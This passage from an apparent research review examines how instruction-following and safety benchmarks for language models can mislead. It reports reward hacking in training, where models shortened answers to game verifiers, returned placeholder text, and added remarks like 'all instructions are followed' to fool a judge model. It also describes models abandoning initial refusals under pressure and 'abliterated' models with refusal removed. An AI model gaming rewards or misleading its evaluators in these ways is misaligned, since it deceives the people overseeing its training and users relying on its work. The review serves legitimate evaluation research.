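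The shrinking answers are stronger evidence than the lower AdvancedIF score. Goldstein and colleagues give no margin of error for the 1.8-point drop, and judge models add noise. On ComplexBench, Zhou and Shbita saw the same judge's scores for identical answers vary by up to 2% between runs. The small drop also suggests that the model gave very short answers mostly to prompts like those in training.

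But training on verifiers can make replies to general requests worse. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 this way, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A company whose customers rarely state checkable constraints could therefore end up with worse replies and almost no benefit.

None of these controlled comparisons used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models might lose less, because they can more often meet a constraint and do the task in the same answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers show that size alone doesn't prevent the problem, but they don't show how much of it comes from training on verifiers.

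### Rewards that also cover the task

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second reward for general quality. A reward model, like the one used to train InstructGPT, rated every answer that had earned any reward from the verifier. A rating above a threshold added 1 to the reward, and a lower rating subtracted 0.5. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the original 33.5, but only 30 on IFBench, so most of the gain in constraint satisfaction was lost.

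A judge model can instead check only whether the answer does what the user wanted. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an answer only if it passed both this intent check and the constraint checks. It measured reward hacking separately, with trap prompts that played no part in the reward. One trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and catches models that return the placeholder "<<title>>". Adding the intent check cut the share of traps that caught the model from 14.53% to 7.60%. The share was 65.74% when the reward came from programs alone. On FollowBench, which the training did not target, scores rose by about four points for both the 7-billion and the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Without the intent check, the model still scored 90.0 on IFEval despite a high rate of hacking, so the IFEval score did not reveal the problem.

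#### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, CALIF, needs no judge model. It restores the missing term log p(y | x) by measuring how likely the model was, before training, to write the answer given the task alone. The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (pieces of text). For a request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the model's full answer before training scored −1.25. After training on verifiers alone, the model wrote one sentence about relativity and then "Every sentence ends with an emoji", which scored −5.05.

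CALIF sets two limits for each prompt before training starts. The original model answers the request once with its constraints and once without them, and both answers get a likelihood given the task alone. The answer with constraints sets the lower limit, and the answer without them usually sets a higher one. The reward then depends on where a new answer falls:

| Likelihood of the new answer, given the task alone | Reward |
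|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Verifier reward only |
| Between the limits | Verifier reward plus 0.1, if the verifier reward is above zero |
| Above the upper limit | Zero |

An answer below the lower limit may do the task worse than the original model did, so it gets no bonus. The upper limit is there because likelihood is also open to hacking. Repeated phrases are very easy to predict, so they score above any natural answer. Tests on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show what each part contributes:

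| Reward used in training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifiers plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

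A common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, did not achieve the same result. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality changed little, from 4.51 to 4.59. On the three benchmarks with broader criteria, it improved 40 of 45 results. But three of the five exceptions were utility scores on ComplexBench, which fell by up to about a point, so CALIF seems to preserve usefulness more than it increases it. It also depends on the original model already answering the task well, because that model's answers set the limits.

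#### Content requirements in LIFT-Train

Goldstein and colleagues reward the model for doing the task by expressing the task as constraints. In their training set, LIFT-Train, each task is to write a document on a given topic, usually from an outline. One section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" three times and describe how the ice hockey world championships began. Programs check the language and how often the word appears, and a judge model checks the content of that section alone. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward and the other constraints for 90%. LIFT-Bench is a test set of 784 tasks from the same generator.

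| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train raised LIFT-Bench by 39.9 points, but the two share a generator and a scoring rule. On the four benchmarks it was not built for, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.1 points. So the content requirements prevented damage but led to little improvement on other benchmarks. Answers did not shrink during training, partly because writing a document takes many words. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, and the answers still stayed at a healthy length. The topics differed from IFTrain's, however, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect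 of the content requirements.

#### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one request, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. For the benchmark *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an average pass rate of 77.9% across the benchmark's three parts, which cover complex single requests, long conversations and system prompts.

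RIFL, the benchmark's accompanying training method, applies the same idea at larger scale. One model learned from expert examples to write rubrics for about 10,000 training prompts, and another learned from human labels to judge answers against them. He and colleagues used RIFL to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1. They also tested the model on benchmarks less similar to its training. Its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, and stayed at about 90 on IFEval. On Arena Hard, where a judge model compares replies to general requests, its win rate rose from 84.8% to 88.8% in the older version and from 30.9% to 31.7% in the newer one.

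This experiment used the largest model of any of the training experiments and is the best sign that instruction following can improve without a loss of general quality. But each figure comes from a single run, and no comparison run used verifiers alone. Rubrics also don't eliminate reward hacking. Early on, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. He and colleagues trained the judge further and added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that stop partway. They also used a different judge, o3-mini, for the final scores, which makes it less likely that the gains come from exploiting the judge used in training.

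### Evidence that the skill carries over

Other results show that training on constraints teaches something general. After this training, Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu 3 improved on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints in all four categories they report. Its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about individual words and from 13.3 to 36.7 on constraints about sentences. Memorising the training constraints could not have produced these gains.

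*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports wider gains. Its method, VerIF, uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a judge model to check constraints on style and content, which make up about 78% of the constraints in the training data. On an early version of Tülu 3 that had only learned to imitate sample answers, the method raised IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5, including gains on constraint types that were not in the training data. It also raised the score on CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraints, from 63 to 72. The training prompts were all single requests in English, but the model also improved on multilingual conversations and on following system prompts. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, although such a low starting score left plenty of room for improvement. A second model's AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

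These results are consistent with the reward hacking because tests with new constraint types still measure only whether the model meets the constraints. A one-word reply satisfies any limit on length or repetition, including one the model has never seen, so a habit of saying very little would by itself raise the IFBench score. At least part of the gain is a real skill, though, since CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, about two-fifths of the 18-point gain from verifiers alone, with no loss of quality.

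What the reward measures also matters. When Peng and colleagues trained only on VerIF's program checks, without its judge model, IFEval still rose from 68.4 to 74.7, but CFBench fell from 63 to 59, below the untrained model. The program checks were enough to improve performance on IFEval's checkable constraints, but the broader improvement depended on the judge, which covered constraints on style and content. A developer's report of "reinforcement learning for instruction following" could describe either kind of reward, so a reader needs to know which one was used.

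### A procedure for checking a reported gain

The company choosing between two checkpoints can start with a few hundred of its own requests. It should give each request to both checkpoints twice, once unchanged and once with a checkable constraint added. A program then checks whether the constraint was met, and a judge model rates how well both answers meet the original request. Some loss of quality from adding the constraint is normal. If the later checkpoint loses more quality than the earlier one, part of its better instruction-following score may come from less useful answers. The company should also separately review the requests where only the later checkpoint meets the constraint, because quality fell most on such requests in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

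The share of answers that both meet the constraints and do the task acceptably is easier to compare than two separate averages. Suppose the earlier checkpoint meets the constraints in 30 of 100 answers, and 27 of those are useful. The later one meets them in 45 of 100, but only 20 of those are useful. Constraint satisfaction has risen by half, but the share of answers that a customer could use has fallen by about a quarter.

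The judge needs checking too, because the quality ratings in these studies come from judge models, not users. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 answers. It accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected and rejected only six of the 227 that people had accepted, so a judge this lenient would miss many poor answers. The judge's instructions also affect its ratings. Yoon and colleagues told theirs to reward depth and creativity, which puts a short but sufficient answer at a disadvantage. The company can have staff rate perhaps a hundred answers and compare their ratings with the judge's. To compare two checkpoints directly, it can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, as Yoon and colleagues did.

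The added constraints should be of types the model did not see in training, which usually rules out those in IFEval. The constraints in IFBench are better if the developer has not trained on them, and new ones based on customers' real demands are better still. Changing the numbers in a familiar constraint is a weaker test, but it can still show that the model learned the constraint too narrowly. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained with one range of values and tested with another, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, their model did worse than when the ranges matched.

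New constraint types still do not test whether the answer does the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a gain of 24.7% on IFBench after training with both verifiers and judge models. The judges may have kept the answers useful, but the IFBench figure would look the same if they had not. A benchmark with rubrics can test whether the answer does the task. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, reports IFEval and IFBench scores beside AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge scores and compares them with those of the checkpoint that stage of training started from. Empty answers are much less likely to produce a gain on all four. The rubric benchmark must also be independent of the training data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), for example, introduces a public test of 75 prompts with 1,559 expert criteria and 1,000 training prompts made in the same way, so a model trained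 on those prompts has an advantage on the test.

Answer length is the easiest thing to track and can give the earliest warning. The median length should appear beside the score at each checkpoint, together with the share of answers that pass in fewer than, say, 30 words. In Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain run, answers of under 30 words with a high reward rose from 28.5% of all answers at step 180 to 38% by step 390. But shorter answers can also be better. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on AdvancedIF's rubrics cut the average answer from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers that met their rubrics in full rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the likelihood bonus more than tripled the length of answers and halved their quality. A large change in length in either direction is therefore a reason to read a sample of the answers before trusting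 the score.

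## Testing instruction following on real requests and longer conversations

Most of the tests so far give a model one complete request, worded in one way, and grade its answer. Users word the same request differently, ask for things that no program can check, and often supply the details over several messages. A gain on IFEval or IFBench helps them only if it holds under these conditions.

### Different wording

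Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built a benchmark called IFEval++ by adding nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. One original calls for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Three of its variants rephrase the request. Three add a harmless extra demand, such as blank lines between paragraphs, which the verifier ignores. The other three change the constraint, for example to "around 450 words", or attach it to a different task if it has no number to change. The score is the share of prompts for which a model passes all ten versions:

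| Model | IFEval | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 |

Part of each drop comes from requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt. If a model passed 95.9% of prompts on each version and its failures were scattered at random, it would pass all ten versions of only about 66% of prompts (0.959 to the tenth power). GPT-5 did better than that because its failures cluster on the same prompts. The lower score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 does worse on a typical variant than on the original. Someone comparing two checkpoints needs the average pass rate over the variants to see whether the gain extends to new versions, and the share of prompts passed in all versions to see how dependable the model is.

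Rephrasing prompts reduced performance the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of prompts, compared with 88.7% for changed constraints or tasks and 86.5% for extra demands. Models seem to handle reworded requests fairly well but fail more often when the answer has to change. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, raising a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures.

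The variants also changed the models' ranking. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval but 7th when models had to pass all ten versions.

Developers can train for this test too. When Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate good answers to further variants of IFEval prompts, the share of prompts it passed in all ten versions rose above 45%. Training on a general instruction dataset lowered that share slightly. But the variants used for training came from the same original prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the improvement may not extend far beyond IFEval.

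#### Instructions that go against habit

Training can also leave a model with habits, such as answering in bullet points, that get in the way when a user wants something else. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, has 1,012 prompts that go against such habits, half in Chinese and half in English. The prompts call for code without comments, text with deliberate mistakes, wrong answers to simple questions, or advice without any lists or paragraph breaks. Language models grade the answers, and their grades matched human experts' 98% of the time.

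On the English prompts, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7, GPT-5 73.7, GPT-4.1 50.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 34.4. Models with similar overall scores can fail on different kinds of instructions. Claude 4 Opus, for example, scored 90.3 when asked for deliberately wrong answers but 47.5 when asked for unusual formatting, while GPT-5 scored 75.3 and 72.7. Several models also ranked lower on this benchmark than on IFEval.

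The ByteDance team attributes the failures to training with conventional sample answers, but it didn't compare any model before and after such training. The team also compares the prompts to an IQ test, whose puzzles people rarely meet in daily life, so the overall score is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The formatting prompts are the most relevant to customers, who may well ask for an answer without bullet points, but each language has only 41 of them.

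### What users ask for

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval* from requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, whereas IFEval started from constraints that a program could check. They took the first message of each conversation, removed code, toxic text and non-English text, and kept the 10% that a language model most confidently identified as containing constraints. GPT-4o then split each request into its separate constraints.

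The result is 7,523 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each. IFEval's prompts average about 1.5. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of them have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. The kinds of constraint differ even more:

| Type in WildIFEval | Example | Nearest constraints in IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Required and forbidden keywords |
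| Focus or emphasis | Concentrate on a policy's economic impact | None |
| Style and tone | Keep the tone informal | None |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | None |
| Quality | Make sure the answer is not biased | None |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words in a text | None |
| Format and structure | Present the data in a table | Bullet points, titles, sections, JSON |
| Length | Write a poem of 16 lines | Numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs |

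Users most often specified what to include or avoid and what to emphasise. IFEval tests inclusion and avoidance only through exact keywords, and it does not test emphasis. It covers length and format well, and models failed these constraints most often in Lior and colleagues' tests. A gain on IFEval may therefore reflect progress on a real weakness, but one that affects a limited share of what users ask for. If a fifth of users' constraints concern length or format, a five-point gain on those alone raises overall constraint satisfaction by one point.

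Even strong models like DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B missed at least one constraint in 25–30% of the requests. Adding constraints to a request gave the model more chances to fail, though it did not make any single constraint harder to meet. For example, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would fully satisfy 81% of requests with two constraints and 66% of those with four.

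The researchers selected requests with clear constraints, so their data show which constraints people write but not what share of requests contain any. Chatbot Arena's visitors also differ from a company's customers, and some of their most heavily constrained requests were attempts to trick a model into saying something forbidden. The company can run the same analysis on its own records by having a language model list the constraints in a few hundred requests and sort them by type. Weighting each checkpoint's score on each type by how common that type is then gives a better forecast than IFEval's fixed mix. For requests without explicit constraints, the company can follow the approach of *WildBench*, which takes 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations and grades the answers against a checklist written for each task.

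The company should run these tests with its own system prompt in place. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reports that giving a model a persona, as many operators do, makes it less reliable on IFEval-style constraints. The drop is mainly on constraints that compete with writing in character, and is smaller for requirements such as titles and section labels.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

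*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the pieces run out, so the model can try several times.

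Fifteen models attempted these tasks ten times in each setting. The tasks ranged from code and database queries to summaries. Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. When the models received the same pieces together in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the changed wording explains little of the loss.

For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi measured a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. So the models could often still do the task, but their scores varied far more between conversations. They tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and build on their own mistakes. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words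 made single answers much more consistent but helped little when instructions came in pieces.

A model that does better than another on complete instructions can do worse when the instructions come in pieces. On complete maths problems, Llama 4 Scout scored 96.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 85.4, but when the problems came in pieces, Llama scored 67.0 and Claude 70.0. Operators can recover only part of the loss by restating earlier messages. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 on complete instructions and 59.1 on split ones. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised the split score to 65.3.

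Few real users reveal exactly one fact per message, and the researchers present their simulation as a way to study models, not to represent typical conversations. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the task into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, always supplying everything the task required and never changing the subject, so Laban and Hayashi think real losses are probably larger. Most of their tasks have a correct answer, so the results measure how well models combine instructions over a conversation, which is a different skill from meeting IFEval's constraints.

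Newer models still have this weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in conversations where users reveal or revise their requirements partway through. It reports drops of up to about 30% from the single-request score. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse with split instructions, and the models that scored highest on complete instructions didn't consistently lose the least. But the loss is avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tests models that retrieve documents before answering, found at least one that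 kept nearly all of its single-question performance.

A better model's lead can also shrink during a conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the opening question (75.2 against 58.2) but by only 8.8 points at the second follow-up. The follow-ups may be harder, which would lower both scores, but a buyer who looked only at first answers would still overestimate GPT-5's lead in later ones.

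Further reinforcement learning can also improve performance in longer conversations. In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, one copy of the model learned to write harder instructions, another learned to follow them, and a frozen copy judged the answers. All five models improved on IFEval, by 2.2 to 5.1 points, and on Multi-IF, a multilingual test of conversations with several turns, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. But the model with the smallest gain on IFEval had the largest on Multi-IF, so the size of a model's gain on one test was a poor predictor of its gain on the other. AdvancedIF's section on long conversations provides a similar test, using expert rubrics.

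### Real people instead of simulated ones

In all these tests, the user is a program or a fixed script. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

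Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right course of action, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. The wording of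 a message also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Differences between the models when tested alone also did not carry over to conversations with users. Without users, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation. This lead may be due to chance.

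Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on exam questions about the same medical topics were largely uncorrelated with the results from real users. They also replaced the participants with simulated users played by a language model. The simulated users got better results than the real ones, varied less, and predicted the real results only weakly. This is a reason for caution about simulated conversations in general, including those of Laban and Hayashi.

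The trial tests medical competence, so it applies to instruction following only by analogy. Its models are also much older than current ones, which may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But neither communication failure is specific to medicine. A software company's customers can also leave out which version they use or overlook the right fix in a list of five. A company can test for this by randomly assigning a few hundred people to the two checkpoints and comparing how many in each group solve a set problem.

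### Correlation across models and change within one

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 160 benchmark scores it examined correlated strongly with human ratings. The ratings came from 2,104 people, who compared models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 in more than 13,000 short and long conversations. The exceptions included safety and adversarial prompts, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings.

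But the study covers only four models, all versions of Llama 2 with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Any two scores that improve with model size will correlate across these models, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into so small a sample. WildIFEval compares more models, but they also vary widely in size, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Its ranking agrees closely with IFEval's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), but even more closely, at 0.96, with the ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The agreement with IFEval therefore probably reflects general capability more than a shared measure of instruction following.

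Two checkpoints of one model usually differ little in general capability. Suppose a benchmark score B and a user rating U both rise with capability C:

B = a × C + t and U = b × C + v,

where a and b are positive constants, t stands for whatever affects only the benchmark, and v for whatever affects only users. Across very different models, C varies so much that it dominates both scores, and they correlate. Between two checkpoints, C barely changes, so the change in B is mostly a change in t, and the change in U is mostly a change in v. Training that rewards word counts can raise t while v stays the same or falls. Here is an invented example:

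| Model | Benchmark score | User rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 65 | 5.5 |
| Large | 80 | 7.0 |
| Largest, earlier checkpoint | 89 | 7.9 |
| Largest, later checkpoint | 94 | 7.5 |

The correlation across all five rows is 0.98, but users prefer the earlier checkpoint of the largest model.

Something similar happened in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B improved almost equally on IFEval, from 73.8 to 78.4 and from 73.9 to 78.6. On WritingBench, which tests writing, Qwen rose from 57.2 to 63.8, while Llama barely changed, going from 47.5 to 47.4. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen gained 3.6 points on IFEval between the first and third rounds but lost 1.5 on AgentIF, which tests following instructions while using tools, though a drop that small may be noise.

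Specialised training can also make two benchmarks rank the same models differently. In the same tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Peng and colleagues' VerIF method scored 87.1 on IFEval, ahead of GPT-4o's 84.8, but 50.8 on WritingBench, where GPT-4o scored 75.5. A developer who cites a correlation between benchmark scores and user ratings to support a new checkpoint should therefore calculate it from the changes in both between checkpoints.

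## Checking what a safety score measures

An unsafe rate depends heavily on both the prompts and the scorer. To know whether users will get fewer unsafe answers, a reader has to check each separately.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so they should measure roughly the same thing. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once. Each benchmark's scorer then labelled the answers to all five prompt sets, which gave 25 combinations of scorer and prompt set. Because every scorer labelled the same answers, any difference between scorers came from the scoring.

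ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer labelled 97.4% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer labelled about 45% of the same answers unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%.

Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive because their sample is small. The gap was widest for models fine-tuned for a field such as finance and for "abliterated" models, whose tendency to refuse has been removed.

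Scorers disagreed most about answers that were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information, or a refusal that goes on to discuss the topic. Prompt selection also contributed to the disagreement. Scorers disagreed more about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which were chosen for their toxic wording, than about answers to StrongREJECT's prompts, which have specific, checkable answers.

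The choice of benchmark hardly changed the ranks of the safest and least safe models, but one finance model's rank varied across nine of the 13 positions. Two checkpoints of the same model usually have similar unsafe rates, so their order probably depends on the benchmark as much as the order of the mid-ranked models does.

### Whether benchmarks agree about a kind of harm

Developers often claim that a model has improved on one kind of harm, such as privacy violations. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked scores for such harms with a test that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske devised in 1959. If a privacy score measures how models handle privacy, two benchmarks should rank models similarly on privacy. Those two rankings should also agree more closely than one benchmark's privacy ranking agrees with its rankings on other harms. Otherwise the ranking depends more on the benchmark than on the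 harm.

The first column of figures below gives the average rank correlation between benchmarks for the same harm. The second gives the average rank correlation between that harm and the others within a benchmark. A harm category passes if the first figure is higher.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
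| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories passed, three of them by less than 0.01, and three more failed by less than 0.03. With only 13 models, such small differences mean little. The results are clearer for hate, political campaigning and privacy, at the bottom of the table, where benchmarks give such different results that a gain on one is little reason to expect a gain on another. These harms depend heavily on context, whereas fraud and malware are easier to define concretely.

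Even a pass is weak evidence that a score measures one specific harm, because the correlations between different harms are also around 0.8 in most categories. A model that is unsafe on fraud, for example, tends to be unsafe on most other harms. The three abliterated models probably strengthen this pattern, since they refuse very few requests of any kind.

A benchmark can also predict use without agreeing with other benchmarks. OpenAI's scores for hate moved with the production rate at every step, even though benchmarks disagree about hate. One possible reason is that OpenAI defines hate similarly in its benchmark and its production labels. A company that defines hate differently would not have that advantage.

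### Several behaviours in one score

HarmBench, on which the later Olmo checkpoint gained 16 points, combines quite different requests in one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined it within HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. They asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which items each model passed. Three other HELM datasets that seem to measure this tendency were not useful for answering that question, because models passed 92–94% of their items on average, leaving little room to measure further improvement. The average on HarmBench was 67%.

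The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models, and σ converts any number into a probability. If one ability is enough, adding others should not improve predictions of results that the fit did not use. Stewart and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the results from 81 models on 398 items and predicted the rest. The best version with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. Giving each model three abilities cut the error to 0.258. These were for direct harmful requests, for requests inside a longer scenario, and for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

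The first two abilities were closely related, with a correlation of 0.785. Copyright was more distinct, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 items. If a later checkpoint passed 60 more of them and changed in no other way, its total would rise by 15 points, but it would be just as likely to help with a cyberattack.

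Combining three abilities in one score also affects comparisons between developers. On 13 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability passed at different rates. When the researchers matched models on each ability separately, only one such item remained. So a difference in total score can reflect how models handle one type of request more than a general difference in safety.

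### How far the tests are from ordinary use

Few benchmarks come with evidence about how models behave outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, covering capability as well as safety. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell a small gain from noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks' definitions were contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example.

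Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% test isolated single turns. A model can refuse a harmful request at first and comply when the user persists. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, measures how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of adversarial tasks, but later took an unsafe action in 8% of the tasks it had refused. GPT-4o refused at first in 57%, and later took an unsafe action in more than a quarter of those. Mistral Large 3 did so after 60% of its initial refusals.

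A single-turn safety score can improve while lasting refusals become rarer. Suppose a model's first refusals rise from 57% to 76% of tasks, but the share of those refusals it later abandons under continued pressure rises from 10% to 50%. The single-turn score rises 19 points, while lasting refusals fall from 51% of tasks to 38%. Few ordinary users press a model this hard, so the problem matters most for products that attract persistent misuse.

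Benchmarks also rarely account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of logged chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their inputs. The results they print for violence and sexual content differ from that column and do not follow from the formula.

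| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Requests per 100,000 | Estimated unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 800. The estimates are poor forecasts of harm, because the formula counts every non-refusal as harmful and assumes that everyday requests are as difficult as the benchmark's. The weighting is more useful for deciding which categories matter. A five-point gain on sexual content would affect about 300 requests per 100,000, and the same gain on hate would affect seven.

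### Gains from refusing more

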